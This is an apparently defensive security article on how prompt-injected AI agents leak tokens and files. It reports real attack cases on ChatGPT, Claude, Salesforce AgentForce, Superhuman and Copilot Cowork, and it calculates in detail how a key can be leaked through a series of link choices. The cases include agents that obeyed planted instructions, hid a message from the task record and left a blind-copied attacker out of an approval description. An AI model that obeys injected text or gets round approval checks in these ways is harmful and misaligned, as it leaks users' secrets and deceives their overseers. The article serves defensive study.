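- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, though users can still upload them.

Users give up a lot in this mode, and OpenAI recommends it only for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. The mode is meant to stop the last step of an attack, in which data leaves. A cached page or an uploaded file can still contain injected text, which may lead ChatGPT to a wrong answer.

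Lockdown Mode has no effect on the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is a serious gap because coding agents often work in folders that contain tokens. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. In company-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which apps and write actions to allow. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through those apps, unforeseen combinations of features or undiscovered techniques.

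### Allowlists and the sites on them

An allowlist suits an agent that needs a few live sites. The safest place to enforce it is a proxy, a separate server that carries all of the agent's traffic. If the agent's computer has no other network connection and the proxy looks up only approved domain names, the allowlist also stops data from leaking through these lookups.

Some tools may bypass the restriction. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that web search and web fetch in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, don't go through its network controls. A company should therefore test the restriction by trying to reach a blocked site with each of the agent's tools.

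The sites on the list can also be unsafe. Antigravity's default list included a public request-logging service, an obvious mistake, but other companies made mistakes that were harder to spot.

#### A domain that had expired

In September 2025, Sasi Levi and the security company Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AgentForce. Willison writes that the attack's instructions arrived through a web form where potential customers leave their details. When an employee asked the agent about one of these sales leads, the agent collected leads' email addresses and put them in an image URL.

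Salesforce's Content Security Policy limited where images could come from, but it still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain, and the email addresses arrived in their server's log.

Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains. A safe list can become unsafe later, so a company should regularly check that it still owns its domains on the list and that nobody has taken over the others.

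#### A form on a trusted site

Willison also reports a January 2026 attack on the email program Superhuman. When a user asked Superhuman's AI to summarise recent mail, injected text in one of the messages made the AI send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form.

Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google runs that domain, but anyone can create a form there, and the form will store data sent in a GET request. The user's browser submitted the emails to a form when it tried to load an image. Superhuman treated the report as high priority and issued a fix.

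#### The attacker's account on a permitted service

Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach very few sites. One is Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could exploit this access.

The user had given Cowork a folder of confidential property files and uploaded a Word document of instructions found online. The document contained a hidden instruction to upload the largest file the agent could find to Anthropic's file service using the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's account. Nobody had to approve the upload. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a second test the stronger Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in the same way.

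Rehberger had already described the method in October 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, as an attack on Claude's ordinary chat product. PromptArmor complains that Anthropic acknowledged that report without fixing the flaw. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* says Anthropic began updating the virtual machine after the Cowork report. In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* reported another attack that sent data out through the file service, from a basic chat session with no added tools.

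A stricter list of domains would not have helped, because the agent needed this domain. The proxy would have had to check whose account each request used. A broker that keeps tokens away from the agent could have done this by replacing any key in the request with the company's own. The upload would then have gone to the company's account, where the attacker couldn't read it.

#### A public download counter

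Claude Code had a similar flaw until version 2.1.163. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the agent could open any page on huggingface.co, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker could make the agent request files from the attacker's own repositories, then work out the stolen data from the download counts.

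The attacker in this case only needed to see a number change and didn't have to receive any text. A reviewer should therefore check both whether outsiders can store anything on the site and what they can see after a request.

#### Writing a narrower list

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, developers who use the tool to let Claude open web pages can approve one part of a site, such as its blog. Approving a whole domain also approves all its subdomains, some of which may hold pages that outsiders wrote. Anthropic also warns about lookalike domain names. A Cyrillic letter can look identical to a Latin one, so a reviewer could approve the wrong domain without noticing.

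A company's own proxy may not be able to apply such a narrow rule, because encryption usually hides everything in a web request except the site's name. To check the page or the account, the company has to let the proxy decrypt the traffic. That takes more work to set up, and secrets could then leak from the proxy.

A narrow list of allowed sites barely limits a support agent that only contacts a delivery company and a payment service, but it blocks most of the web for an assistant that does general research.

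### Only addresses the model did not write

Anthropic's web_fetch tool lets Claude open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. If Claude follows injected instructions to add a token to an attacker's address, the combined address is new, so the tool won't open it.

Willison (2025) considered this the most useful part of the design, but pointed out that many applications paste outsiders' text into the user's message. Addresses in that text then count as permitted. Addresses in the results of tools that the developer runs also count, which can defeat the rule. If one of those tools runs code that Claude wrote, the code can print an address that contains a token, and web_fetch will then accept it.

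By November 2026 Anthropic had added a setting for this problem. *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its documentation, describes url_sources, which lets developers exclude the results of particular tools. Nothing is excluded by default, and a company that gives its agent both web_fetch and a tool for running code should change that default.

The tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a credential, unless the credential appeared in the operator's standing instructions or in the text of a user's message. This exception doesn't cover a token that the agent read in a database result. The content filter helps, but it may miss a token that the agent has encoded or split up. The tool limits addresses to 250 characters, which still leaves ample room for a token.

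Users lose some convenience because the agent can't work out the address of the next page in a catalogue or put a search term into an address, even when that would be harmless. They have to paste the address or wait for a search to find it. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

### Only addresses an independent index has seen

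OpenAI considered domain allowlists for ChatGPT but decided they weren't enough, for two reasons. First, a trusted site may automatically redirect visitors to another address. If a check looks only at the first site, an attacker can use such a redirect to send the request to their own site. Oasis Security used a redirect on claude.com this way in its attack. Second, people visit far more sites than any list could cover, and frequent warnings about the rest would teach them to click through without thinking.

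The redirect problem is less serious for a proxy that checks every connection, because the redirect's destination has to be on the list too. The second objection is stronger, at least for a product that millions of people use for unpredictable tasks, but it matters much less for a company whose agent needs the same three sites every day.

The system OpenAI described in January 2026 checks the exact address instead of the site. A crawler explores the public web much as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens a page or loads an image automatically, the system looks for the address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, ChatGPT can open it. Otherwise the system has the agent try another site, or shows the user a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

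If an attacker's text gets the agent to put a user's token in a web address, that address should not be in the index, because the crawler never had the token, while an ordinary news article probably will be in it. Pages the crawler hasn't found, such as new pages or documents with private links, no longer open automatically. Users can still open them after the warning, but a user who approves a request without reading the warning could send out the token.

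OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL. A page in the index may still contain false information or injected instructions.

According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft applied a fix in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added its first protection in December but left it out of the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone. Rehberger considers the new check a significant improvement but thinks some OpenAI developers may not know about it and may build features without it.

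### Spelling out a key with links

Under both Anthropic's rule and OpenAI's index, an attacker can still learn which of several permitted addresses an agent chose. If a site has a page for each letter, an agent can spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges that it still works against the index. An attacker's site may already have 36 indexed pages, enough for every letter and digit.

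In July 2026 Ayush Paul used links in this way to get personal data out of Claude. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's chat product remembers facts about its users and can open web pages. Paul built a website for a fictional coffee shop that showed its malicious page only to Claude. On that page, he claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users by following links one letter at a time. Each page contained links to the possible next letters, and web_fetch accepted them because they were on a page it had already opened.

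Paul got the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and paid no reward. It fixed the chat product by stopping web_fetch from following links on the pages it had fetched. According to the November documentation for developers, web_fetch is still permitted by default to open addresses found in earlier fetch results. Developers can exclude these addresses with url_sources, but the agent then can't follow links from one page of a manual to the next.

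#### How many fetches a key takes

Information theory gives the smallest number of fetches an attacker would need. A key of 40 random characters, each chosen from 62 symbols (the capital and small letters and the ten digits), holds

40 × log₂(62) ≈ 40 × 5.954 ≈ 238 bits

A choice among 26 links carries log₂(26), or about 4.7 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least 238.2 ÷ 4.7, or 51 fetches once rounded up. More links on each page make the attack faster:

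| Links to choose from | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 239 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 51 |
| 62 | 5.95 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 24 |

To send the key in 51 fetches, the agent would have to convert it into a different number system, which it could do by running code. A simpler scheme would use two links for each character and take 80 fetches. The attacker may need fewer fetches if part of the key is predictable, for example if all keys of that type begin with the same characters.

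Paul's attack was similar in size. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie* calculates that the attack sent out about 143 bits, using 27 links per page and about 30 fetches.

Limiting the number of fetches can therefore protect a long key. With a limit of ten and 26 links per page, an attacker gets at most 47 of the 238 bits, and nobody could guess the rest. Anthropic's tool has such a limit, max_uses, but it is off unless the developer sets it, and it applies only to a single turn of the conversation. If the attack could continue from one turn to the next, six turns would be enough to leak the whole key. A company that builds its own agent should therefore count fetches over the whole session.

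Short secrets are much harder to protect by limiting the number of fetches. A six-digit login code holds only about 20 bits, so the agent can send it out in five fetches, each chosen from 26 links. A limit low enough to prevent that would make the agent nearly useless for research.

Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to leak the same character twice. But an attacker could create a separate set of 62 pages for each of the key's 40 positions, or 2,480 pages, so the agent would never need to open the same page twice.

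The blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם proposes letting the agent follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation, which adds one step for the user. It also suggests watching for a rapid series of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. This check might catch a copy of Paul's attack, but an attacker could easily avoid it by arranging the addresses differently.

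### Enforcement in the operating system

All of these controls apply the same rule whatever the agent has read. A stricter rule could apply only once the agent has opened a file that holds secrets. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, which does this in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so an agent can't avoid the check by switching from its file reader to its terminal.

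Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains instructions to upload the user's Amazon keys:

1. Argus records the user's request and lists the files and sites it names. Text that the agent reads later can't add to this list.
2. The agent runs a command that opens the file of Amazon keys. Argus marks that command as having read sensitive data, and the mark spreads to any program or file that receives data from it.
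3. A second command tries to upload the keys. Argus holds the connection before any data leaves.
4. The user never named the destination, so a separate language model judges whether the upload fits the request.
5. If the model rejects the upload, Argus stops only that command. The agent can continue with the test, but after ten such interventions Argus ends the session.

A program without the mark can connect freely to sites on an allowlist, such as a library of software packages. Once a program has the mark, Argus sends even those connections to the language model. This could have helped against the Cowork attack if someone had listed the folder of property files as sensitive.

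Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones on four models. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | False alarms in harmless scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
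| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

On average, 74.1 percent of the attacks failed with Argus and about 45 percent failed without it, so Argus raised the failure rate by 28.6 percentage points. The 74.1 percent includes attacks the models refused by themselves.

In the 15 credential-theft scenarios, every attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 without Argus, and four succeeded with it. Argus did worse when the attack resembled the user's task. When the instructions arrived in search results, 12 of 15 attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.1. The researchers attribute most of the remaining successes to cases where Argus relied on the judgement of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Argus was much more reliable when a fixed rule could identify the attack.

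The test was also partly unfair to Argus because 15 scenarios put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which Argus is designed to trust. Without those scenarios, 35 of 111 attacks on GPT-5.1 (31.5 percent) succeeded.

The same group may also have lowered CaMeL's score, since CaMeL trusts the user too. On GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8 percent of the attacks and completed 77.0 percent of the tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1 percent and completed 98.2 percent. Kashyap and colleagues had good reason to tune Argus, their own system, more carefully, so the small difference in attacks stopped is weak evidence that Argus is safer. The difference in completed tasks is larger, so tuning is less likely to explain it.

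With Argus, the agents' task completion rate fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across the four models. Argus attaches to an agent in 21.2 milliseconds and requires no changes to the agent's code, but a held connection may later have to wait for the language model's verdict. With GLM-5.2, Argus also raised a false alarm in every harmless web research scenario, which would annoy anyone using it for that work.

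Argus runs only on Linux and follows the programs of one agent on one computer. It can't follow data through a tool that runs on another company's server, because the local kernel handles only the connection to that server. Neither Argus nor a proxy that checks only destinations would reliably stop the Supabase leak, because the tokens left through the database connection that the agent needs.

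## Controlling email, messages and shared records

A network rule that blocks an attacker's website won't stop an agent from emailing out a token, because the email goes to the company's own mail server, which delivers it like any routine message. Chat messages, ticket replies, shared documents and calendar invitations raise the same problem. If an agent needs one of these services, the company has to limit what the agent writes there and who can read it.

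### Who can see the effect

For any write action, the deciding question is who can see its effect. OpenAI builds its advice to Lockdown Mode administrators around this question. For apps that a company trusts, it ranks actions as follows:

| Action | Risk | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Medium | Use with caution, because the agent may read secrets that an attacker wants |
| Writing with limited visibility | Medium, but higher than reading | Enable only if you are confident that only people you trust can see the effect |
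| Writing with broad or uncertain visibility | High | Avoid |

OpenAI advises companies against allowing both reading and writing in apps they don't trust. It gives no leak rates, so its risk ranking is based on reasoning alone. The ranking's most useful feature is that actions count as high risk when it's unclear who can see their effects. An administrator who can't find out should leave the action off.

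The same question applies to five common actions:

| Action | Who can see the effect | What can add more readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Everyone in the address fields, including blind copies | Mailing lists and forwarding |
| Replying to a ticket | The customer and support staff | Software that copies replies into other systems |
| Commenting on a public page | Everyone | Nothing, because the page is already public |
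| Editing a shared document | Everyone with access to it | A public link, or a move to a more open folder |
| Creating a calendar invitation | Everyone invited, and anyone who can view their calendars | An outside guest |

A ticket reply belongs in the high-risk group even if it reaches only one outsider, because that outsider may be the attacker. An email to the whole staff may be safer, even though it has far more readers.

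### A message to oneself that leaked files

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, can read almost everything in Microsoft 365 that its user can. It normally asks for approval before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that it skipped this step when the recipient was the user, and that users could not change this. PromptArmor exploited this exception in five steps:

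1. The user uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for the agent. Five of its 81 lines were the attacker's.
2. The user asked Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork opened the skill.
3. The injected lines described a service that made document previews. Cowork fetched a pre-authenticated download link for each file and put the links in the addresses of images on the attacker's site.
4. Cowork sent the user a Teams message containing the images. Its record of the task did not display the message's contents.
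5. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images. The attacker received the links and could download the files.

Anyone who has a pre-authenticated link can download the file, so the link works like a bearer token. The attacker could therefore steal whole files by putting their links in image addresses, which are far too short to hold the files themselves.

The attack succeeded in all five trials, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 55 percent at 95 percent confidence. The attacker had an advantage because the user had given Cowork the file as instructions to follow. PromptArmor writes that the injection could equally come from web pages or connected servers, but does not report trials of either.

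Microsoft's *Application card* calls approval Cowork's primary safety mechanism and says that "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". PromptArmor's attack contradicts this. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* listed "actions involving other people" among those that need approval, which may still not cover messages to oneself. A company that uses Cowork should test whether it sends a fake token in such a message without approval.

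PromptArmor suggests blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from getting the links, but users then can't download, print or sync those files, or open them in the Word and Excel apps. The block wouldn't protect an API key that Cowork found in an email, because Cowork could put the key itself in an image address. Removing outside images from every message the agent writes would protect both the files and the key, and users would lose much less.

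#### Link previews

A link preview can leak a token before anyone opens the message. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explains that Slack creates previews by default for links posted by users and by apps. Developers can turn off these previews by disabling the unfurl_links and unfurl_media settings in the code that posts the message.

The US government's vulnerability database lists this flaw in Anthropic's now-deprecated Slack MCP server (NVD, *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*). Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* adds Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio to the affected services. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* recommends setting `linkPreview` to `false` for OpenClaw on Telegram. It also offers a test site that records what a preview request sends, so a company can check its own combination of agent and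 app.

These settings work only in programs the company controls. If the agent writes to someone outside the company, the recipient's program may create its own link preview. Removing links from the message works whichever program the recipient uses.

### Limiting recipients and content

The simplest way to stop an agent from choosing who receives an email is to give it a tool with no address field. The model supplies a ticket number and the message text, and ordinary code looks up the customer's address. The tool shouldn't offer copy or blind-copy fields either. The agent also shouldn't be able to create mail rules, because a rule can look like a private setting but forward all future mail, including login codes, to an attacker.

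A personal assistant has to write to many people, so it needs a looser rule. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) checks where each part of a proposed call came from. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to forward a colleague's project notes to a named person, but the agent prepares an email to a different address, which appeared only in an instruction inside a message it had read. The correct verdict is to block the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly notes that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if its instructions determine who receives an email.

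An email to the right person can still expose credentials. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes an agent that loads credentials from a *.env* file while debugging and later includes them in an outgoing email. Even if the email goes to a trusted teammate, the credentials are now in another mailbox, where another agent may read them.

The company can limit the contents in several ways:

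- **Plain text only.** Without links, images or attachments, a message to a trusted person can't contact an attacker's server through an image or a preview. This does nothing if the attacker can read the message, because a token fits in plain text.
- **Templates.** The agent chooses a standard reply, and ordinary code fills in details such as the delivery date. A choice among 20 replies carries about 4.3 bits, so an attacker would need at least 56 replies to get a random 40-character key. A template with a free-text field loses this protection.
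- **Drafts.** The agent writes the message and a person sends it. The draft must not load outside images, or opening it could leak the token before the person has decided anything.

Templates work for replies about delivery dates and refunds, but not for technical questions that need a new answer each time. A company can use drafts for those, but someone then has to spend time on every reply.

### Withdrawing write tools during a session

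An agent can also start with its write tools and lose them when it reads something sensitive. This requires the host to track what the agent has read. *SPA* (2026) explains that Microsoft's FIDES system does this by combining the labels of everything its planning model has seen. A host can then refuse any message that the combined label doesn't permit.

For a support agent, reading a secret is a better trigger for removing outward-facing tools than reading outsiders' text. Removing them after the agent reads outsiders' text would stop injected instructions from making it send anything, but it couldn't reply to a ticket after opening it. Removing them after it reads a secret stops it from sending that secret to an outsider, whether an attacker or a mistake prompted the message. As with SecureClaw, this works only if the software recognises the secret. If the agent saves notes, the label has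 to stay with them, or a later session could read the secret and send it.

Permanently withdrawing an agent's tools can prevent it from finishing its job. *APPA* (2026) attributes this to labels that are added but never removed. An agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to send the email its user asked for. *APPA* lets the agent read untrusted material in a separate branch, which can return only an answer of a limited form. The main session then keeps its tools, as the query model does in the two-context support desk.

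Tracking individual files is less drastic than restricting the whole session. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Injected text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent's request to email the report looks normal because the auditor is an approved recipient, but the paper's monitor has recorded that the report came from the raw rows, so it can block the email.

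Researchers tested the monitor on two small models. Without it, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. With it, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. The attack runs came from only 24 templates. The monitor also needs a complete record of the agent's actions, because it blocks anything it can't trace. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the agent completed only 76.7 percent of ordinary tasks.

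### What an approval screen has to show

Approval fatigue makes people miss dangerous requests, but even an attentive person can't judge details that the approval screen omits. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that a user has asked to email a report to a manager. The compromised agent blind-copies the attacker and omits this from its description of the email.

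Fifteen language models acted as approvers for the request. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but all 15 refused it when software outside the agent's control built the screen from the actual call, which listed both recipients. Across a wider set of attacks, this kind of screen raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30 to 98 percent. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study included no human approvers, so it didn't measure how often people would notice the extra recipient.

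For an email or message, the screen should therefore show:

- every recipient, including blind copies, with a warning for anyone the company hasn't written to before
- the exact text, with invisible characters marked and long passages available in full
- every link, outside image and attachment
- the source of the information in the message and its attachments
- the user's original request, including any restrictions
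- the agent's own explanation, in a separate area marked as untrusted

The system must then send exactly what the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure this in eight approval features, and in four of them the action could change after approval. They also found five agent-building kits in which an agent could make 20 approval requests in a single turn, which encourages people to approve them without reading.

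Hossain and colleagues did test people. They divided 80 volunteers among four screens and asked each to judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
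| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when the screen gave them more information, but the benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the screen that stated it had 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, both screens had seven harmful approvals out of 30. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than an employee who sees one attack a year. Even so, they approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests on the best screen.

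Shortcuts for approving actions can make a good approval screen ineffective. Microsoft's *Use Cowork* describes a preview of the draft email, along with an "Approve All" button and a "Don't ask again" option that covers similar actions for the rest of the conversation. A user who selects that option for a harmless message may also be approving a later one that an attacker dictates. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises companies to prohibit the option for write actions and to block partner plugins that write to outside services. Scheduled tasks have a similar weakness, because Microsoft may ask for approvals when the user sets up the task, before the agent has read the material that might contain an injection. The user then has no message to check.

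### Agents that have to answer strangers

A customer support agent has to send messages to customers, a channel that OpenAI ranks as high risk. Limiting each reply to the person who wrote the ticket doesn't help, because that person may be the attacker. Even with links and images removed, the text of a reply can still contain a token, and people who have to approve hundreds of replies a day check them less carefully. Templates help with routine questions, but a company that wants the agent to write its own answers has to leave the channel open.

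Protection then depends on limiting what the agent can read. The rule proposed on Hacker News would limit it to what the customer may see. The agent could open the customer's own orders and published help pages, but not other customers' tickets, the staff mailbox or internal notes on the ticket, where a colleague may have pasted a password. A database role can enforce part of this limit, but the company also has to check the agent's files, saved notes and other tools.

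Some questions, such as why an integration has stopped working, involve a system that holds tokens. Ordinary code can give the agent only the integration's status, not the row that contains the token. If the answer requires more, the agent should pass the ticket to a member of staff. The company loses some automation, and an injected instruction can still make the agent send a wrong or embarrassing reply, but the agent has no company token to include in it.
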